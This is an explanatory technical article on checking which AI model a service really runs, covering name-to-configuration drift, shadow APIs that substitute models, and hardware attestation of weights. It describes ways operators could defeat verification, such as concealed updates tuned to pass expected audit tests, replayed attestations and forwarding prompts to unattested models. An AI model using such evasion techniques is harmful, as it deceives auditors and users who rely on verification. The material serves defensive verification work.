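# Verifying which AI model is running in cloud, on-premise and edge deployments

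## What it means to know which model is running

Verifying which AI model is running means checking that the system answering a request is the one its provider, owner or manufacturer names. The problem comes up most often with large language models, programs that generate text using billions of learned numbers called weights. Most people reach such a model through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) and see only a name and an answer. A customer may want to know whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. A researcher has to know which system produced a result before anyone can repeat it, and a regulator may need to know whether the system it approved is still in use.

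Suppose a company lets an outside auditor test a new model before release. The auditor sends prompts through a private interface, finds that the model refuses a certain class of dangerous requests, and certifies it. Some weeks later, the company opens the service to the public under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) work through this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* and conclude that nobody can tell from the name alone whether the public service is the model the auditor tested. The certificate may still be true of the system the auditor saw, but later users have no way to tell whether they are talking to that system. Regulators can then re-test on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system, and both are expensive.

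Ordinary software mostly avoids this problem. A firmware audit identifies a file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's exact contents, and a public record of a security flaw lists the affected versions. A hosted AI model has no such public identifier, because the provider assembles the service from many parts for each request.

### Name, weights and served configuration

"Model" can mean the name a customer puts in a request, the weights, or the whole served configuration. The served configuration is everything that shapes an answer: the weights, their number format, the system prompt (standing instructions the provider places ahead of the user's text), filters, sampling settings, serving software, and the routing that decides which machine or model handles a request.

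Some model names are only pointers to a specific model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model called "gpt-5.6-sol". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to offer short aliases that pointed to the latest dated snapshot (frozen version) of a model. Since its 4.6 generation, the undated name is itself the snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, so of two similar-looking names, one may be fixed to a snapshot while the other can move to a newer one. A company may also change what runs under a name without changing the name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, in both ChatGPT and the API, that changed the style of its responses, but do not specify whether OpenAI changed the weights, the system prompt or both.

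A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic promises constant weights for the lifetime of a model ID, but warns that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's notes describe a larger change. On 10 January 2026 the company shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time at two settings, Standard and Light, and mistakenly shortened a third, Extended, as well. It restored Extended on 4 February, so people who had chosen this setting, the longest of the three, got less reasoning than before for 25 days. The notes mention no change to the weights, and if there was none, a check of the weights would have found nothing wrong.

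A service can be designed to send some requests to a different model from the one the user selected. From March 2026, ChatGPT switched paying users who reached their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model they could not pick from the menu. OpenAI announced this, but a user who looked only at the model they had selected could still be wrong about which weights had produced the answer.

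Ristea and Mavroudis give the missing property a name, referential stability, and a definition. Let I be the set of identifiers and S the set of possible configurations. A resolution r is a rule that takes an identifier i and a situation c (a time, a region, a user account) to a configuration r(i; c), or to nothing if the identifier leads nowhere. The identifier is stable over a set of situations C when

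r(i; c) = s for every c in C,

with the same s throughout. A safety claim is "bound" if the identifier it relies on is stable over the situations in which people mean to use the claim and does lead to some configuration. Otherwise it is "unbound": perhaps true of something, but of nothing that a later party can reliably find again.

The definition is useful because it makes stability relative. The same name might be stable for one customer over a week but unstable across two countries over a year. Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier unstable when it leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, so somebody has to decide which differences are material. A new graphics driver may change the last decimal place of a calculation without changing any answer the auditor cares about. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, may matter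 a great deal for one task and hardly at all for another.

### Three ways the link breaks

The link between a name and a configuration can break through routine operation, substitution or a concealed update. Most breaks are probably routine, because providers constantly retrain, patch and rebalance their systems, which need not involve any intent to deceive. In April 2025 users noticed that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main ChatGPT model, had become unusually eager to agree with them. OpenAI traced this to a training update and rolled it back within four days, but the model's name stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held. Routine breaks also include accidents. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded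 answers for weeks before anyone detected them and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. They also count three incidents that year in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or bad updates. A rogue employee's edit is hardly routine, and it shows that the provider itself may be unsure what it is serving.

Providers also routinely serve different configurations to different people at the same time, for example when they release an update gradually, run an experiment on some accounts or apply one country's rules. Two auditors could therefore test the same model name on the same afternoon and reach different systems.

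Model substitution occurs when a seller advertises one model but serves another, or an altered version of the advertised one. The best evidence comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it, often to people in regions where the official service is unavailable. The study found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, then audited three of them in depth at 24 endpoints, each being one model offered by one service. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's responses to chosen prompts with those of known models. Another three differed enough from the official model to be suspicious. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API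 and about 37% through each of the three shadow services.

A drop that large shows that customers were not getting the official service, but overloaded servers, a different system prompt or truncated answers could also lower a score. Zhang and colleagues therefore report evidence of substitution only where the fingerprint matches another specific model. Because the method is probabilistic, they treat even a match as supporting evidence rather than proof. They do not extend the results to the 14 services they left out of the audit. The study used the official providers' endpoints as its baseline and did not audit them.

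The hardest break to detect is a concealed update, in which the provider changes the configuration and tunes the new one to give the old answers on the tests it expects a checker to run. The provider might well learn which prompts matter, because many safety tests are public and it can read the requests sent to its servers. Ristea and Mavroudis distinguish this from substitution because the provider still regards the product as the same system. They describe it as a threat but give no documented case. It deserves attention mainly because an auditor who only repeats the original tests will see the original results.

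### What one provider's label shows

OpenAI's Chat Completions API can return, with each answer, a more specific label than the model name, a short code called system_fingerprint. OpenAI's servers attach this code, which despite its name is unrelated to the behavioural tests that Zhang and colleagues ran. When OpenAI introduced the field, its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) described it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration options. The value would change when the customer altered the request settings, or when OpenAI updated the numerical configuration of its servers, which "may happen a few times a year".

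If that description still held, the code would partly answer the auditor's question. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it did between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They took six OpenAI model names, four of them pinned to a dated snapshot, and sent each one the same prompt in rounds of 100 requests. They kept everything on their side constant, with the same account, US internet address, random seed and temperature throughout. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words, and they set it to zero. They collected 11,600 observations per name, or 69,600 in all.

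| Model name requested | Distinct values | Share of the commonest value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, undated name | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1, snapshot of 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1, undated name | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the model name with the most stable codes, a snapshot then two years old, returned 37 different codes in two months. An auditor who recorded the code on the day of the audit would most likely have seen a different one on the next request. These results support Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that the field cannot serve as a stable reference.

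The numbers do not show that OpenAI changed any weights. A large service runs on many groups of machines with different hardware and software settings. If each group has its own code, one unchanged set of weights would produce a similar table. The study counted codes but did not report whether the answers differed between them. It used one account in one country, so it cannot show whether other customers got different results. The 2023 guide, now archived, covered two older models, so the gap between "a few times a year" and 223 values may only mean that OpenAI has since changed how it assigns the code.

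Overlaps between the codes suggest that they carry some information about the snapshot. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation says it pointed to, and gpt-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 with its own dated version. No other pair of names shared any. Somebody with a full list of which codes belonged to which snapshot could perhaps use the field as a rough identifier. But OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes mean, and a customer would still have to trust the company, since it alone decides what the servers send. The current API reference, OpenAI's *Chat*, marks the field as deprecated, and the company's newer Responses API omits it.

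### Binding a claim to a machine

An identifier that doesn't require trusting the provider usually starts with a hash. A cryptographic hash function H takes a file of any size and returns a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one bit gives, in practice, a different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file that gives the same string. An auditor who computes H(w) for the weights w during the audit can therefore keep a few dozen bytes and use them to recognise exactly those weights years later.

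However, a provider running model B could publish the hash of model A, since anyone can copy a hash. Digital signatures partly address this problem. The signer holds a private key, everyone else holds the matching public key, and a signature passes the check only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check establishes who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether it is true. How far the statement can be trusted therefore depends largely on where the private key is kept. If an employee holds it, the signature is a promise from the company. If it is inside a chip that hashes software as the machine loads it, the result is an attestation, which is a signed statement by a machine about its hardware and the software it is running. The hash recorded at loading is called a measurement.

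A provider that is unwilling to show its weights to anyone, or even to let outsiders confirm a guess about them, can publish a commitment such as c = H(w, x), where x is a long random number that it keeps secret. The provider cannot later pass off different weights as the ones behind c. An outsider who has a candidate file, such as a leaked copy or a freely downloadable model, cannot test it against c without knowing x. Later proofs can refer to "the weights behind c" while the weights stay secret.

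The checker must also rule out replay, since a provider could record a genuine attestation on the day of the audit and resend it for years. To do this, the checker sends a nonce n, an unpredictable number used only once, and receives a signed pair (m, n′) containing a measurement m and a nonce n′. The checker accepts only if the signature is valid under a trusted key, n′ = n, and m = m₀, where m₀ is the reference value, the measurement the checker expects.

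Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334* that the nonce proves only that the machine signed after the checker chose the number. The machine may have taken the measurement long before, perhaps at startup. If somebody can swap the model after loading without triggering a new measurement, a new signature will cover an outdated measurement. The evidence must also come from the machine that is doing the work. A provider with a thousand servers could keep one machine running the claimed model to answer checks and send customers' requests elsewhere, unless something ties each response to the machine that produced the attestation.

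RFC 9334 comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards of the internet, although this document is informational and does not itself set a standard. It supplies the usual vocabulary for the parties to such a check:

- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier appraises that evidence, comparing it with reference values under some policy.
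- The relying party uses the verdict to decide something, such as whether to send a patient's records to the machine.

In the auditor's case, the company's server is the attester and a member of the public is the relying party. The auditor could be the verifier, or could supply the reference values and let someone else do the checking. Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles, which is convenient but sometimes worrying. If the company that runs the servers also supplies the reference values, a successful check shows only that the machine is running what the company said it would run. To show that this is the audited model, the reference value must have been taken from the audited model.

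Any such arrangement depends on a root of trust, a component that produces no evidence about itself, so the verifier has to accept it on someone else's assurance. It is usually a key that the manufacturer has built into a chip, which means the user relies on the chip manufacturer's word instead of the AI company's.

### Cloud, on-premise and edge

How much any of this is worth depends on who has the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust an identical one that someone else owns. For AI models, the useful distinctions are who owns the hardware, who controls the software and who is asking for verification.

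| Setting | Who owns the hardware | Who controls the software | Who is typically asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud: the model runs on a provider's servers | The provider, or a data-centre company it rents from | The provider | A customer, auditor or regulator outside |
| On-premise: the model runs on servers that the using organisation controls | Usually the using organisation | The organisation, sometimes with a vendor's sealed software | Its own staff, its regulator, or the developer of the model |
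| Edge: the model runs on a device at the point of use, such as a phone or car | The person or organisation that bought the device | Often the manufacturer, through updates | The manufacturer, the owner or a safety regulator |

Who distrusts whom depends on where the model runs. In the cloud, an outsider doubts the party that runs the machine. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it, and lists among the threats a deployer who lies about which model it has deployed. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own servers has little reason to lie to itself, and its technicians can hash the weights on the disk. Its regulator is in a weaker position, because the organisation controls both the hardware and the administrator's password.

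In edge deployments, the device's owner may be a suspected attacker. RFC 9334 includes a use case in which a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside its products and wants to hide the model's details from attackers, possibly including the customer. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after a protected part of the device attests to the server. The manufacturer is the relying party. The customer may also want to know which model is in the device, but has no role in the exchange.

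A deployment can fall into more than one of these categories. A phone that handles short requests itself and forwards long ones to a data centre is both an edge and a cloud deployment, and its owner may not notice the switch. Research covers the settings unevenly. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, but bases the ratings on evidence about commercial providers and treats local and consumer hardware as a gap in coverage.

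People who work on the problem disagree about what should count as evidence, and hold four main views. Supporters of hardware attestation would accept a signed report from the machine that loaded the model, if the verifier trusts the chip's maker. Cryptographers want the provider to prove mathematically that the committed weights produced a particular answer, so that nobody needs to trust the machine. Researchers who check outputs use a system's answers to infer which model produced them, or whether the model has changed, without the provider's cooperation. Advocates of audits backed by law would give inspectors a right to see the provider's records and systems, and would make it an offence to mislead them.

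## Hardware attestation: how a machine reports the model it has loaded

A machine has to read a model's files to load them, so hardware attestation can cover the files themselves. Its main attraction is that an outsider doesn't have to guess from the answers which model is running. A concealed update to the weights would change their hash even if the updated model passed all the old tests. The signed statement can also cover the serving software and any settings the machine measures, so it could reveal a change that leaves the weights unchanged.

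The provider discloses only hashes, which do not reveal the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes a system for a model owner, a data owner and a machine operator who do not trust one another. All three can take part without revealing their secrets to one another. On recent NVIDIA chips, a well-configured service usually loses only a few percent of its speed.

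Hardware attestation depends on a chain of checks that begins with a key in the processor. Many descriptions of the chain end before they get to the model.

### From a key in the chip to a measured boot

The chip maker gives each chip a private signing key. In its Blackwell GPUs (graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in AI), NVIDIA fuses the key into the silicon during manufacturing and never exposes it to software or to the host computer. The maker issues certificates for the matching public key, so anyone who trusts the maker's root certificate can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) counts these certificates, and the maker's lists of withdrawn certificates, among the "endorsements" a verifier needs.

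The chip also needs something to sign, and measured boot supplies it. A computer starts in stages: firmware first, then the kernel (the core of the operating system), then the programs that do the work. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the result to a special register. Software cannot write to this register freely. It can only extend it, by the rule

new R = H(old R ‖ m),

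where R is the register, m is the new measurement, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If the register starts at zero, and f, k and s are the measurements of the firmware, kernel and serving software, it ends up holding

H(H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ k) ‖ s).

Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. The firmware hashes the kernel before running it, so if an attacker has altered the kernel, the register already reflects the altered kernel's hash before any of the attacker's code runs. That code can extend the register again, but it cannot undo the earlier measurement, and nobody knows a feasible way to choose further entries that would restore the value an unaltered kernel would have produced.

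A verifier that had only the final value could tell whether everything matched, but not which measurement differed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log needs no protection because the verifier can check it by starting from zero, applying the extend rule to each entry, and confirming that the result equals the signed register. Imamura describes how Linux can continue such a log after start-up by recording the path and hash of files as programs open them. A verifier can then apply rules to individual entries, for example accepting several versions of a program but rejecting a library with a known flaw.

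### What a confidential virtual machine signs

Cloud companies mostly rent out virtual machines, which share a physical server under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read and change everything inside the virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot access. The two main technologies for this are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP.

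When a virtual machine launches, both processors hash its initial memory and put the result in a signed report. Intel's report also includes four registers that software can extend during and after start-up. On AMD systems, a virtual security chip can provide such registers. The chip is a small program that runs at the virtual machine's highest privilege level, where the machine's other software cannot tamper with it.

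Launch measurements are sensitive to details that have little to do with the model. According to *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, a guide from the hosting company Onidel, the AMD value depends on the number of virtual processors, the processor model, the firmware and the kernel image. A customer who rents a machine with more processors gets a different measurement even if the software is identical. The guide also recommends packing the kernel and its start-up options (the "kernel command line") into one measured file, because a malicious hypervisor could otherwise change the options without changing the kernel's hash. This matters because those options can carry the model's identity.

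The report also has fields for outside information. The host can insert a hash at launch, which some systems use to fix a policy listing the containers (packaged programs) that the machine may run. The verifier checks the launch measurement, then the policy's hash, then the container's hash inside the policy. Software inside the machine can fill another field, called report data, with any data for the processor to sign.

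### The GPU's report and the joint verdict

Large language models run mainly on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware and sign their own reports. Intel (2026) publishes sample results for NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. They list the chip model, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on and debugging is off, and whether the nonce and certificates are valid. They do not identify the AI model, because the GPU receives the weights as data after it has started and does not measure them. A GPU report that passes every check is therefore evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware and driver are approved, but not of which model it is running.

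Intel also warns that a GPU is not a complete protected environment by itself. It relies on the confidential virtual machine to manage the data it receives, over an encrypted channel between the two. The verifier therefore appraises both:

1. Software in the virtual machine collects the processor's report and the evidence from each GPU, for up to eight GPUs at once.
2. Intel's verification service checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service.
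3. NVIDIA's service compares the GPU measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version.
4. Intel's service combines the two results in one signed token.

If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Customers can run the GPU check locally, but the local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status.

The samples also show that a genuine report can come from a machine that a careful customer would refuse. In one, a GPU has the wrong driver and firmware versions, and the overall verdict is false even though the other GPU passes. In another, every GPU check succeeds, but the processor's status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists six Intel security advisories. The signatures are valid, and the relying party must decide whether to accept an unpatched machine.

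RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, defines the roles in such a check and describes two routes for the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a signed result back and shows it to whoever asks (the relying party). Intel's token suits this model, and Intel's sample token expires five minutes after issue. In the background-check model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier of its own choice. In the passport model, one signed result can serve many relying parties, but each depends on an earlier verdict, reached under a policy it may not have set. The background-check model gives the relying party more control but also more work for every new connection.

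The choice of verifier matters most when the customer doubts the company offering the service. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* suggests using Google's own verifier "if your trust model allows it". A customer who wants to rule out tampering by Google would have to run a separate verifier.

A dishonest operator might also pair a genuine report from an approved virtual machine with a genuine report from a GPU that the machine isn't using. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a research system that prevents this. Omega runs AI agents (models that can call other software) on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It hashes the GPU's report and puts the hash in the report data of the virtual machine, so the processor's signature covers both reports.

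Every comparison needs a reference value. Google publishes signed values for its virtual machines' firmware, as Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains. For the rest of the software, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file. If only the model's owner can build the program, the data's owner cannot be sure that the running version has no extra function that leaks prompts.

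Even a harmless change produces a different hash. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* notes that a change to the bootloader, kernel, drivers, inference server or any relevant setting alters the measurements, and that somebody must approve the new values before the production keys become available again. Attestation flags every difference between configurations, so the person who approves the new values must decide which differences are material.

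### Tying the report to a connection

A nonce shows that a report is fresh, but does not tie it to the machine that handles the customer's prompts. The usual remedy is to include an encryption key in the report. Software inside the confidential virtual machine generates a private key, which stays in protected memory, and a matching public key pk. It then asks the processor for a report with

report data = H(n ‖ pk),

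where n is the customer's nonce. Omega also includes the hash of the GPU report. The customer checks the signature, the measurements and this value, then uses pk to set up an encrypted connection. An operator who redirects the traffic to a second machine gains nothing, since that machine lacks the private key and cannot read the prompt.

Cohere's client software checks that the attestation covers the key it is encrypting to. A status page cannot replace this check. Cohere's *Verifying deployment* warns customers that the attestation details in the company's web app are a convenience, because nothing binds them to the customer's actual connection.

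The encryption must also end inside the attested machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the service provider decrypts each prompt at the entrance to its network and forwards it to the protected machine. That may be enough for a model owner who only wants to protect the weights, but a customer would have to trust the provider to forward the prompt to that machine.

### How the weights enter the chain

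Every step described so far could succeed with the wrong model on the disk. Boot measurements cover the code and configuration present when the machine starts. The weights usually load from disk afterwards and need their own integrity check, according to the documentation of Tinfoil, a company that hosts models in confidential virtual machines.

An attested system can easily leave the model unidentified, as the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic shows. The program in the protected environment is a generic loader. It sends an attestation to a key service, receives the key that decrypts the weights, and loads them. The same loader can serve many models, so the design is simple and the loader rarely needs to change, but its measurement is the same for every model. The model's owner knows which key the service released, while a customer who checks only the measurement learns only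 that an approved loader is running. A generic loader works well for the paper's aim, which was to keep data and weights confidential.

To identify the model as well, a designer can include the expected hash of the weights in the measured image or configuration. The loader compares the files with this hash and stops if they differ. Loading a different model then requires a different expected hash, which changes the machine's measurement, so the verifier needs to check only that measurement. Alternatively, the loader can hash the weights it receives and include the result in the signed evidence. This is more flexible, but the verifier must check both the hash of the weights and the loader's measurement, because a modified loader could report any hash.

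Omega uses the second method. When a user first runs an application, Omega fetches the model and other components from a registry, measures them and keeps the results in protected memory. After each task, it measures the input, the user's policy and the output, then issues a report that combines these new measurements with the stored ones and the user's nonce. The report therefore gives the user evidence about a particular answer as well as about the machine they are connected to. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar system, which hashes the weights once at start-up and then attests to each output together with the model, the inputs and the system prompt.

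Both systems also measure adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves without altering the main files. If a loader checked only the base model, an operator could add an adapter and the expected hash would still match.

Bodea and colleagues checked Omega's protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. They showed that if a user's check succeeds, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the required application and model. The proof assumes that the processor's and GPU's attestation works correctly and that the connection to the registry is secure. The proof covers Omega's design, but the team evaluated the prototype without the trusted boot and the hardware separation between privilege levels that the design calls for, so nobody has yet tested the full chain as a working system.

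### A worked example with open weights

Open-weight models are the clearest example because anyone can hash their files. Tinfoil's documentation uses a version of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with about 31 billion weights, as its example.

1. Google's model files are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where a commit identifier fixes one exact version of them.

2. A tool called Modelwrap downloads that version and packs it into a read-only disk image. It splits the image into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of hashes until a single root hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. At two bytes per weight the model takes up about 62 GB, or some 15 million blocks of the usual 4,096 bytes, but four layers of hashes are enough to check any one block against the root.

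3. The operator writes the root hash into the machine's configuration file and puts the hash of that file on the kernel command line. The launch measurement covers the command line, and so indirectly covers every weight. In an earlier description, Tinfoil (2026) put the root hash itself on the command line, with the same effect.

4. The machine starts in the order set out in Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*: firmware, kernel, a check of the configuration file against the measured hash, then the weights. The Linux kernel checks every read from the model's disk image against the Merkle tree, so if somebody has altered a block, the read fails.

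5. A customer who distrusts the operator runs Modelwrap on the same commit and compares the root hash with the one in the configuration. From the published firmware, kernel and command line, the customer can also compute the measurement that an honest machine should report.

6. The customer's software sends a nonce and receives the report. It checks the chip maker's signature, the measurement, the GPU verdict, that debugging is off, and that the report data contains the nonce and the connection's public key. It sends the first prompt only if all of these are correct.

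The configuration file also contains the command that starts the inference server, so the same measurement covers the command's settings, such as an option that changes the number format. The command locates the model by a path that includes its root hash, and a separate option sets the name that customers see. An operator can choose any name, but changing the weights also changes the root hash.

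If the weights are closed, the customer cannot repeat the packaging in step 5 and has to get the hash from the developer or from an auditor who has seen the weights.

Imamura proposes a way to avoid relying on the developer's word, which is to run the audit inside a protected machine as well. A public auditing program reads the secret artefact, which could be a set of weights w, and runs tests with published settings. The processor then signs the hash of a record which, for weights, consists mainly of

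(H(w), audit settings, verdict).

A customer who later finds H(w) in a service's attestation can match it to the verdict without seeing w. The idea is at an early stage. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python code, and a safety evaluation of a large model would be a much bigger job. A developer could also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that customers specify in advance the settings they require.

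### What it costs to run

Attestation adds most of its delay at start-up. In Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and an agent's code 1.6 seconds, averaged over 100 runs. Attesting the input and output of a task added about 0.2 seconds. The system can reuse most of these measurements, although the first hash takes longer for a larger model.

Most of the continuing slowdown comes from encryption. The processor and GPU must encrypt what they send each other, and in a server with several GPUs, the GPUs must also encrypt the traffic among themselves. In July 2026, NVIDIA said that inference in confidential mode reached up to 98% of normal performance, which is near the better end of its own results. Its table for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model running on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, shows throughput (tokens, or word fragments, produced per second) falling by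 between 1.0% and 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how much throughput is lost in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but perhaps not of the technology. They ran each test with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs, on one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. Their tuned systems typically lost 1% to 3% of throughput, while systems with standard software often lost 30% to 40%.

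Their explanation for the gap is fairly simple. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so

added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation. The predicted delay was about 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51. Software that bundles the commands and copies finished tokens in the background avoids most of this delay. The performance loss from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. It is greatest when prompts are long and answers short, and reached about 14% on eight GPUs when each answer was 256 tokens.

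Results on the older H100 are more mixed. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a rented Google Cloud machine. They reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the measure used in the other studies, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The first token also took 22% and 28% longer to arrive in confidential mode. The machine had Secure Boot switched off, so it was not fully secured. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause of the slowdown, and better software may remove part of it.

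Bodea and colleagues found that throughput on an H100 differed by less than 3% between an ordinary virtual machine and a confidential one, but this was at a light load of one request per second. Even at that load, the time to the first token rose from 22.7 milliseconds in the ordinary machine to 31.8 in the confidential one. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the performance penalty on the newer H200 shrinks as batches and prompts grow.

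| Source | GPUs | Test conditions | Throughput lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 1 to 32 simultaneous requests | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched software | About 1.5% |
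| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Same model, patched software | About 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% (recalculated) |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% (recalculated) |
| Bodea and colleagues | One H100 | One request per second, up to 512 tokens per answer | Under 3% |

The claim of a small performance overhead is therefore credible for current GPUs with suitable software. A provider that switches on confidential mode without such software could lose much more performance, and Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on systems like theirs.

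### What a valid report leaves open

A correct measurement shows that the approved code was loaded, but that code may still have bugs. A flaw in how the program reads prompts could let an attacker take control of it after the check has succeeded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw. That version would produce a genuine report, and its measurement would still pass if it remained on the approved list, so verifiers must remove old reference values as well as add new ones.

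The approved code might also send the prompt to another machine. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a confidential virtual machine does not restrict the network traffic of the software running inside it. An attested server could receive a request over a properly bound connection, pass it to an unattested model and return that model's answer. To rule this out, somebody has to read the code, or the server has to attest to each output together with the model that produced it. The second method still depends on trustworthy code, because the attested program determines what goes into the evidence.

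When a service has several parts, verifying each one separately isn't enough. Shiina and colleagues describe a provider that writes its records to one log and shows users another, while both logs run approved software. Their solution makes each part attest to which log it is connected to. A service that spreads requests over many model servers has a similar problem, because the customer's check may cover only the first machine to receive the request.

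Attestation can also miss changes made after start-up. The launch measurement does not change while the machine runs, and the later registers contain only what the measured software adds. Tinfoil's system checks disk reads, which protects the weights until they reach memory. After that, the customer relies on the approved program not to modify them or load an adapter without recording it. NVIDIA's guidance for confidential machines is therefore to disable remote and interactive login, which would give an administrator an easy way to make such changes.

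The chip maker remains the root of trust. Anyone who stole the keys behind its certificates could sign a convincing report for any software, and a flaw in the processor's memory protection could let an operator alter a program that had passed every check. Physical access to the server makes some attacks easier, which matters most when the operator holds the machine. Intel's joint appraisal adds little independent scrutiny, since Intel and NVIDIA made the hardware and also run the services that evaluate its reports. Imamura notes that AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a protected environment, rely on the hypervisor for isolation, so a customer who uses one to check a model hosted by Amazon is still trusting Amazon.

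## Attested AI services in the cloud: what an outsider can check

Several companies now run AI services whose client software checks an attestation before it sends a prompt. What an outsider learns from this check depends on what the machine measures, who publishes the reference values, who can check them, and whether the evidence identifies the model or only the software around it. Most of these services exist to keep prompts private, so their designers put much less work into identifying the model than into the other three points.

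### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones, tablets and computers, handles simpler requests on the device and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post introducing the system, Apple promises that nobody except the user can read the data, not even its own staff. It also promises "verifiable transparency", meaning that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers handling real requests run it.

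The user's device enforces much of this:

1. The device prepares a request containing the prompt, the desired model and the settings for generating an answer.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, offers the device a small set of them. It doesn't know who is asking, because a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
3. The device checks each server's attestation and its certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware.
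4. The device compares the attested measurements with the software releases in a public transparency log.
5. It encrypts the request only to the servers that match. A server running unlogged software gets nothing it can read.

Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add to the approved list while the machine is running. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging. These restrictions make it harder for an administrator to change the software after start-up.

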